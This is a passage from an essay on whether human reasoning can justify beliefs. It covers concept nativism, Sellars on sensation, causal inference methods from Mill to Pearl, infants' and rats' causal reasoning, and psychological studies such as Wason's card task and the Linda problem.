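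The most extensive recent defence of inborn concepts is *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024). Laurence and Margolis reject Fodor's extreme view and argue that many concepts are either innate or acquired through specialised learning mechanisms. They give seven arguments, which they claim together make their view the best explanation of the evidence. Some appeal to abilities that appear early in life or in other animals, and another concerns the brain. In *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (2015), they argue that the brain's capacity to reorganise itself does not count against inborn concepts, though many people think it does. For example, brain scans of people blind from birth show that the areas sighted people use for vision respond differently to living things and to tools, much as they do in sighted people, so visual experience cannot have produced that division.

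In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) also think that some concepts would be impossible to learn from scratch. They ask how someone who could represent only how things are would arrive at the idea of how things might have been, since she would not see the point of such a concept.

Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, replies that an innate ability to represent possibilities may need less than the commentators suppose. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses, and the brain cells that represent places fire in sequences that match different routes to its goal. So a sense of what is possible may grow out of an innate sense of place. Spelke accepts six innate systems but thinks that infants learn much else, probably including moral judgement. She also describes infants' concept of an object as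 abstract but poor, since it does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe.

Others doubt that there are any inborn concepts of this kind. Cain reports an objection that goes back to Locke and that the American philosopher Jesse Prinz has revived: everyone agrees that people learn some concepts, so a theory on which they learn all of them is simpler. Cain answers that it may not be simpler overall, because the rest of the body consists of specialised organs, and spiders do not have to learn to spin webs. Other critics think psychologists read too much into how long infants look at things. Spelke replies that experiments in which infants reach for objects give the same results, and that chicks reared under controlled conditions perceive the world at birth at least as well as newborn babies do.

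This dispute has limited bearing on the sceptical argument. An infant does not reach an inborn concept of an object by weighing evidence, so the concept does not involve reason in the strict sense. The fact that a concept is inborn also does not justify using it, because a species could evolve a concept that fits nothing in its present surroundings.

### Sellars on sensation and justification

Sorting things may not be enough for knowing anything about them. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that a bare sensation cannot justify a belief. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, took aim at philosophers who thought that all knowledge rests on sensations, and pointed out that they were inclined to accept three claims:

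- Someone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- People do not have to learn to have sensations.
- People do have to learn to know facts such as that something is red.

Three claims cannot all be true: infants have red sensations without learning, having such a sensation amounts to knowing that something is red, and this knowledge has to be learned. The first two imply that infants know something is red without learning, which contradicts the third. Sellars rejected the second claim because he thought that knowing a patch is red means classifying it, which a newborn cannot yet do.

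According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars rejected Descartes's view that sensing and believing are two kinds of thinking. Later philosophers turned his argument into a dilemma. Either a sensation is like an itch, which is neither true nor false, so it cannot support one belief over another, or it already presents a loaf as brown, so it involves the concept "brown" and someone can ask whether it is accurate.

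Sellars also held that someone who knows by looking that a tie is green must be a reliable judge of green things and know that she is. He described a shop assistant called John who has never seen a tie under electric light. John insists that a blue tie is green until somebody takes him outside. He learns to say that it only *looks* green indoors. Even to say this, he must have the concept "green" and know something about good lighting. Sellars therefore thought Locke was wrong to suppose that people could acquire the concept of one colour by itself and go on to the next.

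This seems to lead to a regress. John needs to know about past cases to know he is reliable, but he could not have known about those cases unless he already knew he was reliable. Sellars answered that John can now remember having called things green when they were green, although he did not know at the time that they were green.

Reliabilists reject this requirement. They think Smithies's toddler can know who is at the door without knowing that she is a good judge of who is there. Alston's regress argument against having to certify every source of belief also counts against the requirement. But someone who drops the requirement can still accept the dilemma about sensations, which shows that a sensation supports a belief only if something connects it to the concepts in that belief. Reliabilists will say that a reliable process is enough to connect them. Sellars disagreed about what justification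 requires, because he thought that the person had to be able to give reasons.

### Sorting things and reasoning about them

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what it takes to have a concept. Carruthers, in *Human Knowledge and Human Nature* (1992), distinguishes several senses of having a concept. In one of these senses, a creature has a concept if we can explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires that involve the concept. He thinks some mammals, such as dogs, have concepts in this sense, but a creature whose behaviour is too inflexible does not.

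Margolis and Laurence describe two stricter standards. Gareth Evans held that someone has a concept only if she can combine it freely with her other concepts. If she can think that the loaf is stale and that the brick is heavy, she must also be able to think that the loaf is heavy. John McDowell linked concepts to rational reflection, including the ability to justify how one uses them. By either standard, the systems Spelke describes do not contain concepts, because each works on its own and responds automatically to a narrow range of things. Margolis and Laurence reasonably think this does not affect the question of where concepts come from, but it does affect what someone can do with them.

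Experiments can settle some of this. Tests with new examples show whether an animal has a category or has only memorised cases, and the pigeons passed these tests. Experiments on newborns, or on animals kept from relevant experiences, can show whether a category is inborn. Evans's standard is also partly testable. Researchers could have one person frighten a pigeon that pecks at pictures of people for food, then see whether it becomes wary of people in general. If it did, it would be using the category for a new purpose, though that would fall well short of combining it with every other category it has.

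Whether having a concept requires the ability to justify using it depends on what role concepts are supposed to play in knowledge, so no experiment could settle the question. Either answer creates a problem for the sceptic.

If she says that having a concept requires strict reason, then anyone who understands her argument has strict reason, because the argument contains concepts such as "observation" and "cause". She can then no longer claim that humans lack strict reason, though she can still claim that nobody has shown it to be trustworthy. If being able to sort things is enough for having a concept, then the pigeons and infants are good evidence that people can form concepts without strict reason, and step 4 is wrong about concepts.

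The sceptic might reply that an inborn way of sorting could be a bad one, but grouping things is not in itself a mistake. Someone who had a single word for loaves and bricks would believe nothing false until she expected a brick to nourish her, and that expectation is an induction. The sceptic can still ask why things that look and smell alike should also nourish us alike, but this is Hume's question about the next loaf, not a further problem about how people form the concept "bread".

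## Whether observation can tell us about causes

In step 3 the sceptic says that nobody has observed what bread does in general, and that nobody has observed it *causing* anything. Suppose she drops the first objection and grants that people know every frequency, including how often they will feel well fed after eating bread in the future. That would settle Hume's question about the next loaf, but people would still not know what causes what.

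### The same frequencies from different causes

In a hypothetical village, half the people eat bread on any given day. Of those who eat it, 80 per cent feel well, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. So 40 per cent of villagers eat bread and feel well, 40 per cent do neither, 10 per cent eat bread but don't feel well, and 10 per cent feel well without eating bread.

Perhaps bread makes people feel well. Or perhaps half the villagers feel well for other reasons, and this gives them an appetite for bread. If 80 per cent of the well and 20 per cent of the unwell eat bread, the figures are the same. Or perhaps half the villagers sleep well, and good sleep improves both health and appetite. The figures are again the same if about 89 per cent of good sleepers and 11 per cent of the others eat bread, and the same percentages feel well.

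These stories lead to different predictions when somebody intervenes, for example if the mayor makes everyone eat bread, or if a doctor gives everyone a medicine that makes them feel well and has no other direct effect.

| What causes what | Bread-eaters who feel well, before anyone interferes | Villagers who feel well if all must eat bread | Villagers who eat bread if a medicine makes all feel well |
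| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread makes people feel well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Feeling well makes people eat bread | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Good sleep causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Knowing which event came first can rule out some causal explanations. If everyone eats breakfast at eight and a survey asks how they feel at noon, then how they feel at noon did not make them eat, assuming that causes never come after their effects. But how well they slept could still affect both whether they eat breakfast and how they feel at noon.

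An association can even be the reverse of the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an invented drug. Among patients who choose for themselves, survival is 43 percentage points higher for those who take it. Yet 25 per cent of patients would survive if everyone had to take it, and 40 per cent would survive if nobody could. This happens because a quarter of the patients have a trait that lets them survive on the drug, and they are more likely to choose it, while everyone else who takes it dies.

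### Mill's methods

In 1843 Mill set out five methods for finding causes by comparing cases. Each works by ruling out possible causes, and each needs an assumption that the comparison does not supply. A dinner after which some guests fall ill can illustrate all five.

- **Agreement.** The three guests who fell ill ate different things, except that they all ate the bread, so the bread is to blame. This assumes that one thing made all three ill and that it is on the list of things they ate.
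- **Difference.** Twins ate the same dinner, except that only one had bread, and only he fell ill. This assumes that the twins differed in nothing else that matters, such as whether they had washed their hands.
- **Agreement and difference together.** All the ill guests ate bread and none of the healthy ones did. Someone still has to assume that the two groups did not differ in some other way that nobody wrote down.
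- **Residues.** The host knows how sleepy the wine makes people, and blames the rest of their sleepiness on the bread. This assumes that the effects of wine and bread simply add up.
- **Concomitant variations.** The more bread people ate, the more ill they were. Mill concluded only that the two are connected somehow through causation, since something else might explain both, and even this assumes that the pattern is not a coincidence.

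With its assumption written in, the method of difference becomes a valid deduction:

1. Something that differed between the twins made one of them ill.
2. The only difference between them was the bread.
3. So the bread made him ill.

The second premise is that there was no other difference, but the observer has at most failed to notice one. The first premise relies on the principle that every event has a cause, which Kant tried to prove in the Second Analogy. Mill thought people knew this principle by induction from the causes they had already found. His defence is circular in much the same way as using induction to justify induction.

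Mill's methods are still good advice. A doctor who compares the twins has a much better idea of what to suspect than one who does not. But what she learns depends on which differences she already believes could matter. She would not think to list the order in which the guests took off their coats, for example.

### Common causes

The methods are also hard to apply to causes that only make their effects more likely. In a book published posthumously in 1956, Reichenbach proposed a principle that links causes directly to probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always together. Most people would suspect an underground source that feeds both.

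Suppose that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Then either one causes the other, or they have a common cause that accounts for the association. A common cause accounts for the association when A and B are independent both among cases where it is present and among cases where it is absent. Within each group, learning whether A occurred doesn't change the probability of B. Philosophers say that the common cause screens A off from B.

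In the village, 40 per cent of people both eat bread and feel well, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. If the sleep explanation is right, eating bread and feeling well are independent among good sleepers and among bad sleepers. About 79 per cent of good sleepers (0.887 × 0.887) and about 1 per cent of bad sleepers (0.113 × 0.113) then have both traits, and averaging the two groups gives 40 per cent.

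Something can meet the formal conditions for a common cause, including screening off, without being one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*. If bread raises people's blood sugar, and only this makes them feel well, then blood sugar screens off bread from feeling well. But blood sugar is a link between the two, not a cause of both.

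The common cause principle may also be false. Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, but nobody thinks they have a meaningful common cause. Defenders reply that the two rising series are not associated in the relevant sense, because figures from different centuries are not repeated draws from the same probability distribution. That is a fair answer, but it means that anyone who uses the principle must first assume that their cases are such draws.

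Physics provides a harder case, in which measurements on pairs of particles that have flown far apart can give associated results, although neither measurement seems able to affect the other. According to the encyclopedia entry *Common Cause Principle*, a single common cause behind all these associations would limit their strength, and experiments have repeatedly exceeded this limit, called Bell's inequality. The derivation of this limit assumes, among other things, that the experimenters' choice of what to measure is independent of the common cause.

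### What a third variable can reveal

The American philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and separately the computer scientist Judea Pearl, developed Reichenbach's idea into methods for finding causes from data. They draw causes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no way of following arrows back to where one started. They then ask which graphs could have produced the independences in the data. The simplest version needs three assumptions:

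- **The Markov condition.** Once someone knows a variable's direct causes, she can learn nothing more about it from any variable that is not among its effects.
- **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data comes from the arrows. None is due to influences that happen to cancel out.
- **Sufficiency.** Nobody has left out a common cause of two of the variables.

If two variables are associated, a causal arrow in either direction fits the data. The table below shows the possibilities for three variables. In its first three rows, each effect copies its cause nine times in ten, and any variable with no cause in the graph is on half the time.

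| Graph | Are X and Y associated? | Are they associated among cases with the same Z? | Chance of Y if someone forces X to occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X → Z → Y | Yes | No | 0.82 |
| Y → Z → X | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| X ← Z → Y | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| X → Z ← Y | No | Yes | 0.5 |

No one can tell the first three graphs apart by observation alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues use the first two to show that knowing every independence may not be enough to predict what an intervention would do. The last graph, however, produces a pattern that none of the others does. Suppose X and Y are tosses of two fair coins, and Z is a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. The tosses are independent, but once the bell has rung, the first coin has a 2/3 chance of being heads, and if the second turns out to be tails, that chance rises to 1.

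Someone who saw only these frequencies, and knew nothing about coins or bells, could work out which way the causal arrows point. Each coin is associated with the bell, so each is linked to it. If the bell caused either coin's result, or if one coin influenced the other through the bell, the coins would be associated with each other, and they are not. So both arrows must point at the bell. The observer has inferred the direction of causation without intervening or using the order of events.

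People can sometimes tell from observation which of two variables causes the other, if they assume more about how causes work. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that the direction may be recoverable when chance enters the process in the right place. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is the same number plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Whatever X is, Y exceeds it by 0 or 1 with equal chances. But the uncertainty about X depends on Y, since X must be 1 when Y is 1 but may be 3 or 4 when Y is 4. If people assume that the random part of an effect does not depend on its cause, only X → Y fits.

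### Doubts about the assumptions

Faithfulness fails in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, in which patients fall into four equal groups. The first group takes a treatment and dies, and would have died without it. The second takes it and recovers, and would have recovered without it. The third goes untreated and recovers, and would also have recovered with treatment. The fourth goes untreated and dies, but treatment would have saved them. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. Yet if everyone took it, three quarters would recover.

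Spirtes and his colleagues argue that such an exact balance would be an extraordinary coincidence, because a perfect cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the influences came from any smooth probability distribution. This assumption about priors is mild, but it is least plausible where a mechanism maintains the balance. A house with a good thermostat burns more fuel on colder days and stays at the same temperature, so the indoor temperature shows no association with the fuel, although the fuel heats the house. Bodies regulate themselves in much the same way. With limited data, nobody can distinguish an exact balance from a near one, and near balances are much more common.

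Cartwright, a philosopher of science, attacked the Markov condition with an imagined factory whose process makes a chemical 80 per cent of the time, and gives off a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given that the process is running, the Markov condition requires the chemical and the pollutant to be independent, so they should occur together 64 per cent of the time, but they do so 80 per cent of the time. Defenders answer that some further detail of each run must determine whether the chemical appears, and that including this detail in the graph restores the condition. That is probably true of factories, but it is less obvious that there is always such a detail, and the experiments on particles give some reason to doubt it.

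### What people learn by interfering

Intervening helps identify causes because it replaces whatever usually determines a variable. If a mayor decides who eats bread, appetite and good sleep no longer affect who eats it. So if the bread-eaters still feel better, neither can be the reason. A randomised trial assigns people by coin toss instead.

Following Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues describe three levels of question, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. At the first level, we ask how often people who eat bread feel well. At the second, we ask how many would feel well if everyone ate it, and at the third, whether a particular man who ate it and felt well would have felt well without it. The researchers prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which concerns how far answers at one level settle questions at the next.

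For any system of causes that produces some set of observations, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently when somebody interferes. For almost every system, there is also another that would give the same results in every observation and every experiment, but differs in what would have happened to particular individuals. "Almost" means that a system picked at random would have zero chance of being an exception. More data would not help, because the systems' results would match even over an infinite number of cases.

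Even a randomised trial can fail to show whether a treatment caused a particular patient's death. In one possible world, half the patients recover whether or not they are treated, and the rest die either way. In another, half recover only if treated, and the rest recover only if untreated. A trial gives the same result in both worlds, with half of each group recovering. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, and would have lived without it in the second.

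Cartwright's slogan for this was "no causes in, no causes out". In *Nature's capacities and their measurement*, Cartwright (1994) defends an empiricism opposed to Hume's, in which people start from single cases of one thing causing another and work up to laws. Bareinboim and colleagues treat their theorem as a formal version of the slogan, but stress that causal inference is still possible because assumptions can supply what observations lack. The slogan needs some care, because the observer who works out that the coins affect the bell assumes no *particular* causes, only general claims about how causes show up in frequencies, and still infers particular ones.

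A follower of Hume could object that an intervention is only one more event. People can observe the doctor handing out medicine and count what follows, so all their knowledge of causes may still come from associations, provided they watch the right things. This seems partly right, but they also have to believe that the doctor's decision affects bread-eating only by making people well, and that nothing that influences the decision also affects appetite. If she gives the medicine to people she meets at the bakery, the result is weak evidence because they may already eat more bread. A coin toss is a better way to choose because people are confident that it has nothing to do with appetite, but that confidence is also a belief about causes.

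### Whether people can see causes

Some philosophers reject the starting point of this argument because they think people directly see one thing cause another. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that verbs such as "push", "carry" and "cut" already describe causing. On her view, someone who watches a knife go through a loaf sees it cut the bread, without having to connect two separate movements.

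There is good evidence that people have the experience of seeing one thing cause another. In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a black square that moved until it touched a red one and stopped. The red square then moved off at the same speed. Observers reported seeing the black square set the red one in motion, according to *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*. A short pause or a gap between the squares destroys the impression, as *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* notes.

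Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested six-month-olds in 1987. Some infants watched a film of one brick launching another until they lost interest. Others watched a version in which the second brick moved off only after a delay. The experimenters then played each film backwards. Reversing either film changes the direction and order of the movements, but reversing the launch also swaps which brick pushes and which is pushed. Infants regained more interest when the launch was reversed than when the delayed version was, which suggests they had noticed which brick did the pushing. Bélanger and Desrochers (2001), in *Can 6-month-old infants process causality in different types of causal events?*, again found that infants of this age recognise causality in a direct launch.

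This counts against Hume's view that people get the idea of one thing making another happen only from long repetition, though infants have seen many collisions by six months. It gives less support to Anscombe's view. In Michotte's film, neither square launches the other, because both are patches of light controlled by the projector. So people can have the impression that one thing is making another move when it isn't, and this impression depends on timing and contact, which Hume thought we could observe. The impression may still be a reasonable guide to causes, as vision is in general, and someone who trusts her eyes when she sees a loaf needs a reason to distrust them when she sees a knife cut it. But even if she does see the knife cut the loaf, that doesn't show her what knives will do in the future.

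### Children with a machine and rats with a lever

Collisions are a special case, because people cannot see other causes at work, such as bread nourishing someone. To study how children find hidden causes, the American psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues built a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. They told children the blocks that set it off were "blickets".

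In one version of the experiment, block A sets off the machine by itself, block B does not, and the two together set it off twice. In the other version, A sets it off three times out of three, and B, on its own, fails once and then works twice. The machine lights up on two of the three occasions when B is on it in both versions, so a child who merely counted would give the same answer about B each time. But children of three and four mostly say that B is a blicket, a block that sets off the machine, only in the second version. They seem to see that A accounts for B's successes in the first. This relation is called screening off, and Reichenbach built his principle of the common cause on it.

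*Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* reports that most children can do this at 19 months. Most 19-month-olds fail a harder task, but most two-year-olds succeed. In that task, two blocks together set off the machine, one of them alone does not, and the child has to pick the other.

Toddlers also seem to consider whether somebody is intervening when they judge causes. In *Mind the Gap*, they watched a block slide up to a base, after which a toy aeroplane started up. If a barrier had hidden how the block began to move, they later looked longer, as if surprised, when the aeroplane started even though the block had stopped short of the base. They did not do this if they had seen the block start moving by itself. A follow-up tested whether toddlers inferred that a hidden hand had moved the block, which would explain why they treated its movement as a cause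 only when the barrier was there.

Even rats may distinguish between observing an event and causing it. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light came before a tone, and separately that the light came before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they checked the food trough, as if they had inferred that there had been a light and so there would be food. They checked it less when they had produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever. A causal reasoner should do the same, just as someone who hears the doorbell expects a visitor unless she has pressed the button herself.

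It is less clear whether rats reason like this. In *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) suggested more simply that a rat busy with a lever has less time to visit the trough. When they repeated the experiment and recorded both lever presses and trough visits, rats that pressed more did visit the trough less. They also failed to reproduce a crucial part of the original result, that the lever made a difference only when the light had been a common cause of the tone and the food. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) added that a model with only learned associations can produce the same behaviour as the rats. They appealed to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do.

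Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, thought that both sides had measured too little. They reproduced the main effect with 20 rats and recorded several kinds of behaviour every two seconds. Just before pressing the lever, the rats that pressed it had been nosing the trough more than the others. While the tone sounded, they also spent at least as much time as the others at the far end of the cage, so the lever was hardly delaying them. They argue that the best explanation is that hungry rats search for food with their noses and then switch to grabbing at things, and that a press marks the switch. The same pattern appeared around presses that produced no tone.

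Bowers and Timberlake also found a flaw in the original reasoning. The rats could see during the test that the light was off, so a rat that thought the light caused the food should have expected no food, whether or not it had made the tone itself. Bowers and Timberlake conclude that this experiment is weak evidence for causal reasoning in rats, not that rats lack it.

So children think about causes before they have reason in the strict sense. Toddlers who pick out blickets can hardly have the concept of one claim supporting another, and six-month-olds certainly cannot say why they looked longer. Whether they use something like causal graphs or a system of associations, they have reason in the broad sense, and that is enough to produce beliefs about causes. The sceptic is therefore wrong if she means in step 4 that nobody could form such beliefs without weighing evidence. She can still ask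 what entitles the child, or an adult who thinks in the same way, to trust them.

### Which assumptions people can test

Observations support causal conclusions only when combined with further assumptions. The table lists these assumptions and ways to check each one.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | How people can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Good sleep is behind both bread and health | Record sleep and see whether the association disappears |
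| Faithfulness | Two influences cancel out | Change one of them, for example by switching off the thermostat |
| Markov condition | A cause produces its effects jointly, as in Cartwright's factory | Look for a further detail that explains the remaining association |
| Clean intervention | The doctor gives the medicine to people who are already hungry | Choose by coin toss, or see whether different ways of choosing agree |

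None of these checks is conclusive. If the association remains after sleep is recorded, there may be another common cause. If nobody finds a further detail in the factory, a defender of the Markov condition can say that they have not looked hard enough. Each check also relies on the other assumptions, since switching off the thermostat is informative only if nothing else changed at the same time. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) emphasizes the assumptions that underlie all causal conclusions. An advantage of Pearl's graphs is that people can see what they are assuming and argue about one arrow at a time.

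People cannot test all their assumptions at once. Someone could always suppose that a hidden factor fixes both how the coins used to assign treatments land and who will recover, so that no trial has ever shown that a treatment works. Every result fits this hypothesis, just as every loaf so far fits the hypothesis that bread will turn poisonous at midnight. People dismiss it because they give a low prior probability to one factor coordinating so many coin tosses with so many recoveries.

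The woman with the loaf needs few of these assumptions to decide what to eat, though. She has eaten bread when she was hungry, when she was not, and when there was nothing else, and she felt fed each time. To expect the same today, she has to assume that eating it by choice this morning is like eating it by choice before. This is an ordinary induction about what follows her own actions. The other assumptions are needed much more by people who cannot interfere with what they study, such as astronomers, and by anyone who wants to know whether yesterday's bread, and not a good night's sleep, made her feel better.

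## What psychology and evolution show about the reliability of reasoning

People may have a good method of reasoning and still follow it badly. Step 5 of the sceptical argument, that humans lack reason or cannot show that theirs is trustworthy, is partly a claim about how people think. Psychologists have been testing this claim since the 1960s, and some of their results seem to support the sceptic.

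### Four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, in which a person sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person has to say which cards she must turn over to find out whether they obey the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

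Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) report in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* that only five of Wason's 128 students got this right. Most chose the A and the 4, or the A alone. Stich (1985) describes in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* people who looked at the hidden part of a card they had not chosen, agreed that it broke the rule, and still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

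People do better with some rules than others. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments of three kinds. Some used abstract rules about letters and numbers, and others used everyday rules, for example about how people travel to different places. The third kind used rules about what people are allowed to do, for example that only those over 19 may drink beer, and asked who might be breaking them. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each set of cards, leaving out those who made rarer choices.

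| Kind of rule | Experiments | Both cards that could break the rule | Only the card matching the "if" part | Both cards that the rule mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | 104 | 19 | 36 | 39 |
| Everyday | 44 | 29 | 23 | 37 |
| What people may do | 80 | 64 | 13 | 19 |

Bruckmaier and colleagues gave two versions of the Wason selection task to 2,643 pupils in Luxembourg. Only 14 per cent solved the version with letters and numbers, and 29 per cent solved the one about postage.

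Most people see that they should check the drinker who looks too young, which shows that they can look for cases that would break a rule. But this task is easier than Wason's, because people take the drinking rule as given and only have to catch those who break it. Wason's students had to test whether a rule was true.

In *Optimal data selection*, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choices are rational by a Bayesian standard if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 100 ate a suspect loaf and 100 are ill, and a doctor wants to know whether everyone who ate it fell ill. A healthy person will almost certainly say he did not eat it, whether or not the loaf is to blame. The doctor learns much more by asking an ill person, since all the ill people ate the loaf if it is to blame, but only about one in a hundred did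 if it is not. Asking an ill person corresponds to turning over the 4.

This is a good defence of a habit, but Wason asked only about the four cards on the table, and of those the 7 needs to be turned over and the 4 does not.

### Linda

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two Israeli psychologists, tested a simple rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version of the experiment, people had to say which of two statements was more probable:

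- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Yet 121 of 142 undergraduates (85 per cent) chose it as the more probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge a statement's probability by how well it fits the description of Linda. This often works, since typical cases are usually common, but adding detail can make a statement fit better while making it less probable.

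In later experiments, people made the mistake less often. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two statements to students in California. Among those who answered alone, 58 per cent made the mistake when there was no reward for a right answer, and 33 per cent made it when a right answer earned four dollars.

Some of the mistakes may come from the wording. Someone who sees both statements might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, avoided this problem by showing each of 1,032 people only one description of a group and asking how many of 100 people like Linda would belong to it. The average was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers who were also feminists. But nobody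 in this experiment contradicted themselves, because different people gave the two estimates. The effect did not appear with another character, James, a rebellious artist's son. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like him would be Republicans and 15 would be both Republicans and artists.

People also make this mistake when the chances are explicit. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips out of ten. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from a bag with the same mix and the other from a bag with eight blue chips out of ten. The team's chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and the single player's is 0.2, but 29 per cent of adults thought the team more likely to win. Marshall and Meins found that thinking aloud reduced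 adults' mistakes about characters like Linda but not those about chips.

### Reasoning in groups

The psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9 per cent of the individuals solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups.

Many of the successful groups probably found the answer by discussing it, rather than by having one member who already knew it and persuaded the rest. If 9 per cent of people can solve the task alone, only about 38 per cent of groups of five and 43 per cent of groups of six would contain such a person. Later experiments also found large improvements, though smaller than Moshman and Geil's. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, report two of them, one by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu and the other by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.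 The table gives the percentages of right answers.

| Task | Experimenters | Alone | In groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wason's cards | Moshman and Geil | 9 | 75 |
| Wason's cards | Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9 | 50 |
| Wason's cards | Mercier and colleagues | 20 | 63 |
| Linda, no reward for a right answer | Charness and colleagues | 42 | 74 |
| Linda, four dollars for a right answer | Charness and colleagues | 67 | 90 |
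| Recognising valid arguments | Massolo and colleagues | 68 | 81 |
| Recognising invalid arguments | Massolo and colleagues | 74 | 70 |

The Linda figures are for groups of three whose members talked before answering separately. These groups did slightly worse than they would have if a member who saw the answer had always convinced the other two.

Working in groups did not help people recognise invalid arguments. One such argument was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would still be true if every writer were a famous woman who did not act. Groups did worse than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

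The French cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain these results by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge their arguments. Someone trying to persuade others benefits from looking for evidence on her own side, and can leave them to find the evidence against it. She will therefore reason badly alone, when nobody is there to object. But listeners who accepted bad arguments would often be misled, so people should be better at judging arguments than at producing them.

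Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to solve problems and give their reasons, then showing them one of their own arguments as if it were somebody else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument, and they did so more often when its conclusion was wrong. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, similarly notes that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognising them.

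Mercier and Sperber can also explain why the groups failed with the famous women. If everyone already believes a conclusion, nobody has a motive to attack the argument for it. Their claim about evolution is harder to test, because students might reason well in groups today even if reasoning evolved for some other purpose.

### Whether experiments could show that people are irrational

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2012) argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, that no experiment could show that people are irrational. He thought that people get their standards of good reasoning by collecting the inferences that seem right to them and finding the principles that fit these best. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, has to start from the same inferences.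 Cohen concluded that this competence cannot conflict with the standards.

Cohen compared this with grammar. English speakers make slips, but it makes no sense to say that their whole community is wrong about English grammar. In his view, the mistakes in experiments are similar failures of performance, unless people lack some specialised training or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

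Some reasoning errors seem to be more than slips. Wason's students kept defending their choices after seeing the card that refuted the rule, and Tversky and Kahneman found that doctoral students with advanced training in statistics did little better on the Linda problem than other students. Stephen Stich and the American psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that a bad rule might fit the inferences someone finds right. For example, many people think black is due after a run of reds at roulette. Some might still think so after careful reflection, but that would not make it a good way to predict the wheel.

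Cohen's argument has the same limitation as Strawson's defence of induction. If people's own judgements define good reasoning, they reason well by that standard even if most of their conclusions are false. And even if every mistake is a failure of performance rather than competence, people's reasoning can still be unreliable, just as an accountant who understands addition perfectly but is constantly distracted produces unreliable accounts.

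The American philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to rule out widespread irrationality in another way, arguing that we can describe someone as having beliefs only if we treat her as rational. Stich replied that we need only treat her as similar to ourselves. We can easily imagine choosing the wrong cards, so we can describe the beliefs of people who do.

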